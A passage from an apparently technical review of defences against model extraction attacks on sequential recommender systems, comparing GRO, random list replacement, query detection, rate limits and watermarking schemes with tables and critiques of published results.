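*Watermarking Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by GRO's four authors and a fifth colleague, measured how much GRO worsens recommendations for users. It compared BERT4Rec targets trained with and without GRO, using the official code. The table gives percentages, with the undefended target before each slash and the GRO target after it. The last column shows the HR@10 expected if the undefended target's top 100 items were randomly shuffled. This is a tenth of the undefended HR@100, because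 shuffling puts the true item in the top ten a tenth of the time that it is on the list.

| Dataset | HR@1 | HR@10 | HR@100 | HR@10 if shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MovieLens-1M | 3.65 / 2.58 | 20.16 / 18.08 | 60.60 / 58.83 | 6.1 |
| MovieLens-20M | 2.80 / 2.26 | 14.96 / 13.95 | 47.05 / 45.79 | 4.7 |
| Steam | 12.13 / 11.99 | 19.93 / 19.87 | 43.72 / 42.92 | 4.4 |
| Beauty | 0.42 / 0.45 | 2.96 / 2.85 | 11.74 / 11.06 | 1.2 |

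On the MovieLens datasets, GRO does most of its harm at the top of the list. It lowered HR@1 by 29% on MovieLens-1M and 19% on MovieLens-20M, but HR@100 by only about 3% on each. This is consistent with how the swap loss works, since it keeps pulling unlikely films towards first place. On Steam, users lose almost nothing in the top ten.

The NDCG results look similar, apart from a probable misprint in the paper, which gives an NDCG@100 of 16.97 for GRO on MovieLens-1M. That figure could be right only if nearly every chosen film ranked between 21st and 100th were in 100th place. A value of 17.97 would fit the other numbers.

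Zhang and colleagues conclude that GRO inevitably makes the target model worse, and that even a small loss of utility could be expensive for a commercial service. They compare only the utility of the defended models, so their 2024 results are not a second test of how well GRO protects against extraction.

### Shuffling is easy to beat

According to the table, HR@10 on MovieLens-1M is three times as high with GRO as it would be with shuffling. Almost any mild defence would preserve more utility than shuffling, so comparing GRO with the undefended target is more informative.

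The results in the charts also depend on K, but neither the text nor the captions give its value. Zhang and Chen write that GRO preserved utility better than shuffling on both MovieLens datasets but slightly worse on Steam. Those two statements don't both hold at any K reported in the 2024 paper (1, 5, 10, 20 and 100). Up to K = 20, GRO easily beats shuffling on all three datasets. At K = 100, it is slightly worse on all three because shuffling keeps the same 100 items on the list.

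For HR, the description of Steam therefore fits only when K is close to 100. The NDCG claim doesn't fit even at K = 100, since shuffled Steam lists would have an average NDCG@100 of about 9.2%, compared with 19.8% for GRO. Perhaps the Steam model in the original experiments lost much more utility than the one trained in 2024, or shuffling was handled differently in the charts.

The meaning of the Steam result depends on K. If K was near 100, the copies made from shuffled lists recommended about as well as the undefended target, so shuffling gave no protection. If K was 10, the copies only matched a target that had already lost more than three quarters of its hits.

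A fairer test would compare defences that reduce recommendation quality by the same amount. For example, an operator could shuffle only some of the lists. Shuffling about 15% of them on MovieLens-1M, about 10% on MovieLens-20M or 0.4% on Steam would lower HR@10 as much as GRO does. An operator could also shuffle only the items below tenth place, which wouldn't change HR@10.

Zhang and Chen don't test whether the gradients are necessary either. The swap loss mostly pulls up the student's highest- and lowest-scored items, so one could use randomly chosen items instead and see whether the copies do better. If they don't, the operator wouldn't need the student model.

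### Choosing the strength of the defence

The best value of λ, which sets the strength of the swap loss, was 1 on MovieLens-20M, 0.1 on MovieLens-1M and 0.001 on Steam. Zhang and Chen found no obvious relation between λ and GRO's performance. However, they noticed that the best λ on each dataset was close to the value of the swap loss at the end of training, and they left explaining this to future work.

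This doesn't help an operator choose λ in advance, because the final swap loss is known only after training and probably depends on λ itself. The operator would have to train a defended target for each value of λ, attack each target, and compare the copies. If researchers choose λ using the same attack that they report, the defence will look stronger than it would against a new attack. Zhang and Chen don't describe how they guarded against this.

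For Steam, λ is only 0.001, so cross-entropy cancels the swap loss's upward push on an item the user didn't choose by the time the item's predicted probability reaches 0.1%.

In the undefended Steam model, the games ranked 21st to 100th include the user's next choice 18.8% of the time, or about 0.23% per place. By this rough estimate, the swap loss can lift an unlikely game to about the bottom of the list, which would explain why users lose so little. It does not easily explain why the copies would become much worse. However, the estimate treats each history separately, while in training a change for one history also affects others. Even so, the Steam result needs independent replication most.

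### Attackers missing from the tests

Zhang and Chen used one way of generating queries and one loss for the surrogate. Their experiments don't show how GRO would perform against other attackers, so any prediction has to rest on how GRO works.

An attacker could ignore the order of each list and train the surrogate only to score listed items above unlisted ones. This should avoid much of the damage, because most of the 100 listed items probably stay the same under GRO. Its signal for each history pulls up at most two items, apart from ties, and the small drop in HR@100 is consistent with mostly unchanged lists. The surrogate would get less information about order, but it could recover some of it because items that suit a user well also appear on the lists for many similar histories.

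*A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* uses a position-weighted loss, which gives the top of the list more weight when training the surrogate. This could help or hurt the attacker, depending on the dataset. On MovieLens, GRO seems to do most of its harm at the top, so the surrogate would copy more of the errors. On Steam, the top is nearly intact, so the weighting would probably help.

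An attacker might also weaken or avoid the defence by sending random histories. GRO trains on real histories, so its changes to the target's lists may not carry over to random ones. Copies of undefended targets recommended about as well when trained on random histories as on autoregressive ones.

An attacker can use a language model, as Zhao and colleagues do, to write histories meant to resemble real ones. If the histories do resemble real ones, the attacker would see much the same altered lists as real users. A copy that learned these lists well would be about as useful as the defended target.

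GRO might also degrade autoregressive queries by putting odd items on the lists the attacker draws from, but the effect is probably small. If each list of 100 contains one odd item and the attacker draws uniformly, a history of 200 items will contain about two of them. A language model that chooses items by preference would probably skip most of them.

An attacker with some real data might repair the copy through further training, as with the defended language models described earlier. On MovieLens-1M, the 10% sample that Zhang and Liu allow would cover 604 users and about 100,000 choices. GRO can't alter these choices because they come from the users, not the target. A fair test would include a surrogate trained only on the real data, to check whether the stolen lists add anything.

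The code for GRO is public, so an adaptive attacker can study it. GRO makes certain listed items fit the student badly, so the attacker could leave out the worst-fitting item on each list. In the earlier six-item example, the altered list of items 1, 4 and 2 gave the student a loss of 4.1. All of that loss came from comparisons involving item 4, so leaving out item 4 reduces it to zero.

This trick works only once the surrogate is fairly good, because early in training the item that fits worst is often one the surrogate still needs to learn. In the same example, item 2 caused all of the student's loss on the unaltered list.

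Profile pollution can work even when the attacker plans it using a poor copy of the recommender. GRO concentrates on a couple of items per history, so the copy may still learn enough about most other items. GRO therefore probably protects against manipulation less than its effect on HR suggests.

### Other targets, repeated runs and scale

BERT4Rec was the only target in the original experiments. An operator could also apply GRO to NARM or SASRec, because the swap loss uses only the target's scores. But Yue and colleagues found these models easier to copy than BERT4Rec, so GRO would have to hinder copying more to give them the same protection.

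Collaborative filtering models such as LightGCN are further from what Zhang and Chen tested. Wang and colleagues copy these models by inventing users instead of histories. A student for such a model would have to take users as input, and it's unclear whether changes learned for existing users would also affect the lists the attacker's invented users receive.

Zhang and Chen don't mention repeating their runs, and neural networks trained from different random starting points can give different results. The number of test users allows a rough estimate of the sampling error in the 2024 figures, but not of the variation between training runs. For MovieLens-1M, with 6,040 users, the standard error of an HR@10 near 20% is about half a percentage point, so GRO's loss of 2.1 points is too large to come from the choice of test users alone. On Steam, the loss of 0.06 points is about the size of the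 standard error, so the true loss could be zero. The slight gain in HR@1 on Beauty is also within the sampling error.

Zhang and Chen say that GRO slows training down, but they don't say by how much. Training on a large catalogue would also take a lot of memory. With ten million products, the swap matrix for one top-100 list would have a billion entries. At four bytes per entry, the matrices for a batch of 128 histories would need about 512 gigabytes.

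An operator could avoid this by working with item numbers instead of full matrices, as the earlier analysis suggested. It would still have to train the student, which is as large as the target, and a platform that retrains every day would have to do this daily. Retraining could also hinder an attacker if GRO raised different items in the rankings each time, because lists collected on different days would then be inconsistent.

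### Changing only the close decisions

Citations of GRO in later extraction papers don't show that the defence still works. For example, Zhao and colleagues call it effective in their review of earlier work, but their main experiments attack undefended targets.

A more recent defence has a similar aim but works differently and doesn't build on GRO. *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lin and Liu, 2026) covers systems that predict the value of each option and then choose the best combination. In its recommendation test, a linear model predicts click rates for five types of video from 18 facts about a user, and the system recommends up to three types. The attacker sees the recommended types but not the predicted rates.

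Most answers give this attacker little information, because many different predictions lead to the same choice. Queries near a decision boundary give much more. If the third and fourth types are almost tied, a tiny difference between the copy's predictions and the target's can change the choice. The attack therefore uses the current copy to find such queries, sends them to the target, and refits the copy. Under suitable conditions, it can recover the linear model completely, apart from the scale of its predictions.

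The defence changes answers only near these boundaries:

1. The system finds the best choice.
2. It looks for neighbouring choices that would become best if the vector of predictions turned by an angle of ε or less.
3. If there are any, it picks at random from these and the best choice.
4. It saves the pick and reuses it whenever the same set of candidates comes up, so repeating a query doesn't help the attacker.

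Elmachtoub and colleagues prove a limit on what this costs. Measured by the system's own predictions, the average loss in value is at most

$$L\,\varepsilon\;\mathbb{E}\,\|c\|$$

where L is the largest distance between two possible choices and ‖c‖ is the length of the vector of predictions. GRO has no comparable guarantee, so an operator has to measure the loss after training.

If a copy reproduces all the altered answers, there is also a proven lower bound on its average error, measured as the angle between its predictions and the target's. On artificial data with ε at 0.0015, copies of the defended system had larger errors after 3,000 queries than copies of an undefended system, but the errors kept falling as the attacker sent more queries.

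In the video test, Elmachtoub and colleagues used data from 1,000 users, 800 for training and 200 for testing. Stronger settings of the defence increased the copies' errors but also harmed the system's performance more. The defence worked best against the attack that looks for decision boundaries, probably because that attack sends more of its queries where the defence changes the answers.

The guaranteed error is small, however. It can't exceed ε, and 0.0015 radians is less than a tenth of a degree. The measured errors can be larger, but a copy with only the guaranteed error would make nearly the same recommendations as the target. The guarantee therefore does more to hide the model's exact weights than to stop a competitor from using the copy.

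The same idea could work for ranked lists if a recommender swapped neighbouring items only when their scores were nearly equal. This should harm users less than moving up the items a student ranks last, but a copy that gets only near-ties wrong would still be a good recommender. To make a copy useless, a defence has to teach it larger errors, which users may also see. Elmachtoub and colleagues leave nonlinear systems and attackers who explicitly model the defence to future work.

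## Defences that do not use gradients

GRO needs a second network and extra training, and it makes recommendations somewhat worse. Whether it is worth using depends on how much protection simpler measures could provide. An operator can reveal less in each recommendation list, add random errors, watch for suspicious queries, or make accounts harder to get. A watermark can help the owner prove copying afterwards, though it doesn't prevent it.

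### Returning shorter lists

The simplest defence, which requires no new model, is to return ten or twenty items instead of a hundred. The attacker's pairwise loss uses 19 comparisons for a top-10 list, compared with 199 for a top-100 list. In Zhao and colleagues' LLM4MEA experiments, shorter lists produced worse copies of the recommender.

Shortening the list affects only users who scroll past the cut-off. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on MovieLens-1M, the undefended BERT4Rec's HR@100 was three times its HR@10, so someone who browses all 100 films would lose many good suggestions if the list were cut to ten. The limit also has to cover everything a visitor can load, because an attacker can keep pressing a "show more" button that reveals the next ten items.

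An attacker can partly make up for short lists by sending more histories. Exposure bias in autoregressive histories is also worse when each list has only ten items to choose from, so mixing in random histories would probably help the attacker.

### Replacing a tenth of each list

Zhao and colleagues tested a defence that replaces 10% of the items in each list with random items from the catalogue. They attacked a NARM trained on Beauty with 5,000 histories. The table gives the results without and with the defence. Recall@10 comes from the lenient test against 100 random items, on which the target scored 0.518.

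| Attack | Agreement@10 | Copy's Recall@10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random histories | 0.626 / 0.356 | 0.470 / 0.365 |
| Autoregressive histories | 0.321 / 0.323 | 0.364 / 0.360 |
| LLM4MEA | 0.639 / 0.448 | 0.467 / 0.397 |

The defence clearly harmed the two stronger attacks. Even if the researchers measured agreement against lists that contained the random items, that would only lower it from 0.626 to about 0.563, so most of the drop must come from worse training. About 19% of the neighbouring pairs in a defended list include at least one random item, and the pairwise loss trains the copy on a meaningless order for each of these pairs.

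The defence may not have weakened the autoregressive attack further because it also improved the attack's queries. An attacker who draws the next item from a defended list picks a random product about a tenth of the time. Over 5,000 histories of 50 items, that adds about 25,000 random draws, enough to include over a third of Beauty's products. Random histories worked much better than autoregressive ones on this dataset, so the wider coverage could have offset the errors in the lists. This explanation is a guess, and the autoregressive copy was already poor before the defence.

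Zhao and colleagues call the effect on users slight but give no figure. If the operator chooses the positions at random, each correct recommendation has a 10% chance of disappearing, and a random replacement is almost never the item the user wanted. Hit ratios should therefore fall by about a tenth at every list length. For the BERT4Rec on MovieLens-1M, HR@10 would fall from 20.2% to about 18.1%, almost exactly the drop that GRO causes. On Steam it would fall from 19.9% to 17.9%, whereas GRO barely lowers it. About one in ten of the products users see would also be random.

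An operator could replace only the items ranked below tenth, which would leave HR@10 unchanged. But an attacker who suspected this could train on the top ten alone.

If the operator draws new replacements for every request, repeating a query removes most of them. Suppose an attacker requests the same top-100 list from Beauty three times and keeps the items that appear at least twice. A genuine item appears in each answer with probability 0.9, so it passes with probability

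$$0.9^3 + 3\times 0.9^2\times 0.1 = 0.972$$

Any given product outside the list appears in an answer with probability about 0.00018, so a false item passes in only about one list in 180. Three requests therefore recover 97% of the genuine list with hardly any errors.

The operator could prevent this by computing the replacements from the history and a secret key, so that the same history always gets the same list. An attacker could respond by changing the history slightly, for example by shuffling it. Item order barely affects BERT4Rec's recommendations on Beauty, so the recommender would return nearly the same genuine items for the shuffled history, but with different replacements. An attacker could also train a first surrogate, delete the listed items that it scores very low, and train again. Zhao and colleagues didn't test the defence against any of these responses.

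### Detecting suspicious queries

An operator can also try to identify attackers by what they ask. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, developed a detector for image classifiers that compares each client's queries with one another:

1. For each new image, find the distance to the closest earlier image from the same client that the classifier put in the same class.
2. Once there are more than 100 distances, discard any that are over three standard deviations from the average.
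3. Run the Shapiro–Wilk test, which gives a number between 0 and 1 that is lower the less the distances resemble a normal distribution. Raise an alarm if the number is below a threshold.

PRADA relies on many attackers altering images by a fixed step, which makes the same distances between queries recur. On handwritten digits, it detected one attack after 120 queries and another after 5,560, with no false alarms. On traffic signs, a threshold with no false alarms missed one of four attacks. A stricter threshold caught all four but produced many false alarms for a simulated car that photographed each sign repeatedly as it approached.

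Like that car, a recommender's ordinary users send successive queries that differ only slightly, because each new purchase adds one item to a shopper's history. An operator would also need a way to measure the distance between two histories, and something to replace the image classes. Even then, PRADA would not start checking an account that had requested only 50 lists, which is all an attacker needs to build one 50-item history.

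Juuti and colleagues estimated that an attacker who knew the detector could avoid it by adding three to ten times as many dummy queries as useful ones. This is a lower bound, because they calculated which distances would fool the detector, but their simple attempts to make images with those distances failed. They also note that an attacker can avoid detection by spreading queries over enough accounts.

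Later attacks on classifiers didn't need either trick. In *ES Attack* (2020), PRADA flagged none of 300,000 synthetic images, and the researchers judged PRADA too slow for a live service. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA is insensitive to natural images from a different dataset, even when they make up 30% of the queries.

*Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) proposes a defence that looks for inputs unlike the training data and returns wrong predictions only for those inputs. This reduced the copies' accuracy by up to 40% and the target's by less than 0.5%. Like Mori and colleagues' second theorem, the defence relies on attackers' queries differing from ordinary ones.

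For a recommender, this approach would work best against random histories. Autoregressive histories are harder to flag because every item after the first comes from the target's own list, so a detector that uses the target's scores to find unlikely choices would miss them.

The operator could instead look for histories that follow the recommendations too closely. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, BERT4Rec's top 100 recommendations included the user's next item 43.7% of the time on Steam and 11.7% on Beauty (HR@100). The rate would be 100% for an autoregressive history, because every item after the first is chosen from the recommendations. The difference would be smaller on a live site, where people can click on recommended items. An attacker could also hide the pattern by adding random items, which can improve the copied model on sparse data.

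Short random histories are hard to flag too. If real Beauty customers choose from the top 100 about 12% of the time, independently at each step, about 37% of customers with nine purchases would choose nothing from the top 100 after their first item. A random history of nine items would usually look the same. Giving misleading recommendations to everyone with such a history would harm a large share of honest customers.

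### Limiting requests and checking accounts

In their survey, Zhao and colleagues list access control and query monitoring among the measures available to companies that offer machine learning as a service. They warn that full defences can be hard to afford at scale.

A limit on requests per account does little against an attacker with many accounts. To send 5,000 histories of 50 items, an attacker could open 5,000 accounts and request 50 lists from each. A limit of 100 lists per account per day wouldn't slow this down. The attacker can also make fewer requests by choosing several items from each list, as in LLM4MEA's shortcut. At five items per list, a 50-item history takes about ten requests.

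Limiting the number of accounts should therefore help more than limiting each account's requests. If a usable account costs ten cents, the 5,000 accounts would cost $500, far more than the $7.69 that Zhao and colleagues spent on a language model for one attack. An operator could raise the price of an account by requiring a phone number, though this would put off some visitors. Waiting before personalising a new account's recommendations would also raise the price, but new customers would get worse suggestions.

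A shop could also base its recommendations on purchases instead of clicks. An attacker would then need to make 250,000 purchases to build the same 5,000 histories, but the shop would lose the information it gets from browsing.

The evidence for these measures is mostly indirect. The tests with smaller query budgets show what a successful query limit could achieve, especially for SASRec, but not whether an operator could enforce one. Juuti and colleagues' point about multiple accounts suggests that enforcing a limit would be the main difficulty.

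### Training a secret sequence into the model

A watermark is a hidden pattern that lets an owner recognise a copy. Zhang and colleagues developed Autoregressive Out-of-distribution Watermarking (AOW) for sequential recommenders. It reverses the way an attacker builds fake histories:

1. Train an ordinary recommender and choose a starting item, such as the least popular one.
2. Submit the history so far and draw the next item at random from the 100 items with the lowest scores.
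3. Repeat until the secret sequence has the chosen length.
4. Add many copies of the sequence to the training data and train a new model. On MovieLens-1M, Zhang and colleagues added 604 copies to the 6,040 real histories.

To test a suspected copy for the watermark, the owner submits the first item of the secret sequence, then the first two, and so on, and checks whether the next item in the sequence appears near the top of each list of recommendations. An ordinary model would rank these items close to the bottom. Shuffling the recommendations can't remove the watermark if the owner only checks whether an item is on the list.

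With a sequence of five items, the marked target ranked the right item first every time on all four datasets. The mark reduced recommendation accuracy less than GRO did. On MovieLens-1M, HR@10 fell from 20.2% to 19.7%, and on Steam it barely changed. The size of the reduction may depend on the model, though. *Green-Red Watermarking for Recommender Systems* reports that AOW reduced NARM's HR@10 on MovieLens-1M from 27.6% to 23.2%.

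Zhang and colleagues then used 3,000 autoregressive histories to copy the marked BERT4Rec. For sequences that started with the least popular item, the table gives the share of secret items that the copy ranked first, followed by the share it ranked in its top ten.

| Dataset | 2 items | 5 items | 20 items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MovieLens-1M | 100% / 100% | 26% / 100% | 0% / 11% |
| MovieLens-20M | 100% / 100% | 74% / 100% | 92% / 100% |
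| Steam | 100% / 100% | 25% / 100% | 0% / 69% |
| Beauty | 100% / 100% | 25% / 75% | 0% / 0% |

Short sequences survive copying better but provide weaker evidence of it. A two-item sequence allows only one test, and an unrelated recommender that ranked MovieLens-1M's films at random would have a 1 in 342 chance of putting the secret film in its top ten. A five-item sequence allows four tests. If the tests were independent, the chance of that recommender passing all four would be about 1 in 14 billion. Training the original recommender on several short sequences might combine better survival with stronger evidence, but it could reduce the recommender's utility more.

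Someone who obtained the marked model itself could also try to remove the sequence by further training. Zhang and colleagues tested this on MovieLens-20M, using generated histories amounting to 1–20% of the original data. The mark often remained at up to 10% and mostly disappeared at 20%, but the models that lost it also recommended much worse.

A thief who offers the copy as a service could more easily evade the owner's check by screening incoming queries. To check the copy, the owner has to submit the secret sequence, which is deliberately unlike real behaviour. In the green-red experiments, a simple detector based on item popularity and transitions found every AOW sequence. A thief could run such a detector and return a list of popular items whenever it flagged a query.

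### Favouring secret groups of items

*Green-Red Watermarking for Recommender Systems* presents GREW, a watermark that doesn't need special test sequences. For each history, a secret key marks about a third of the catalogue as "green", giving similar items the same colour where possible. GREW slightly raises the scores of green items that are already near the top of the list. To check a suspect model, the owner counts the green items across many of its lists. Green items filled 45% to 59% of the top 20 places in marked models, compared with 30% to 34% in unmarked models.

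GREW reduces recommendation accuracy only slightly. For BERT4Rec on MovieLens-1M, HR@10 fell from 20.30% to 20.25%. The paper also reports that GREW survives copying much better than AOW, but it compares the share of secret items the copy recovered for AOW with a statistical confidence level for GREW. When the owner counts only first-ranked items, the copy's 95.9% confidence corresponds to a 4.1% chance of a false alarm, far above the paper's limit of 0.001%. The result is much stronger when the owner counts the top 20.

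The statistical test also needs a better baseline. The paper's formula calculates how many standard errors the share of green items lies above the expected 33%, and the owner claims the model if the result exceeds 4. An unmarked SASRec had 33.9% green items in 120,800 places, which gives 6.9, so the owner would wrongly claim it. Two copies of marked models scored 5.1 and 6.5, so they wouldn't stand out from this unmarked model under the same baseline.

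GREW made copies agree less with their targets. Agreement@10 fell from 0.424 to 0.326 for SASRec and from 0.498 to 0.419 for BERT4Rec. However, the BERT4Rec copy's Recall@10 rose from 0.754 to 0.771, so a competitor could still have used it.

*Data Watermarking for Sequential Recommender Systems* (2024) marks a whole dataset or one user's history so the owner can tell whether someone trained a recommender on that data. This could expose an attacker who trained on stolen histories, but it isn't designed to show that someone copied a model from its recommendation lists.

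Zhang and Chen didn't consider watermarking a primary defence because it can't prevent theft. To check for a watermark, the owner also has to suspect a particular service and be able to query it. If an attacker keeps the copy private and uses it only to plan manipulation, the owner may never be able to test it.

### How the defences compare

An operator can combine these measures because they act at different stages, but the combined benefit may be less than the sum of the separate benefits. For example, random replacements could remove a watermark's secret item from the list before the attacker sees it. The table compares the measures one at a time.

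| Defence | When it acts | Cost to users | What the operator needs | Tests against adaptive attackers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shorter lists | When the target answers | Little, unless users browse far down | A limit on all the items a visitor can load | None in the LLM4MEA experiments |
| Random replacement | When the target answers | About a tenth of hits, by estimate | A random draw, preferably fixed for each history | None in the LLM4MEA experiments |
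| Query detection | While queries arrive | False alarms, especially for unusual users | Stored queries and a measure of distance between histories | PRADA on images: dummy queries or many accounts can defeat it |
| Rate limits and account checks | Before or during querying | Extra steps for visitors, or worse recommendations for new users | A way to link accounts to real people | Indirect evidence only, from the use of many accounts |
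| Watermarking (AOW) | After a suspected theft | 0.2% to 4% of HR@10 for BERT4Rec, but 16% in one NARM test | Retraining, a secret sequence and access to the suspect's service | Copying and further training, but not thieves who block the owner's test queries |
| GRO | During training, before any theft | 0.3% to 10% of HR@10 for BERT4Rec | A student model, longer training and a suitable λ | None in Zhang and Chen's experiments |
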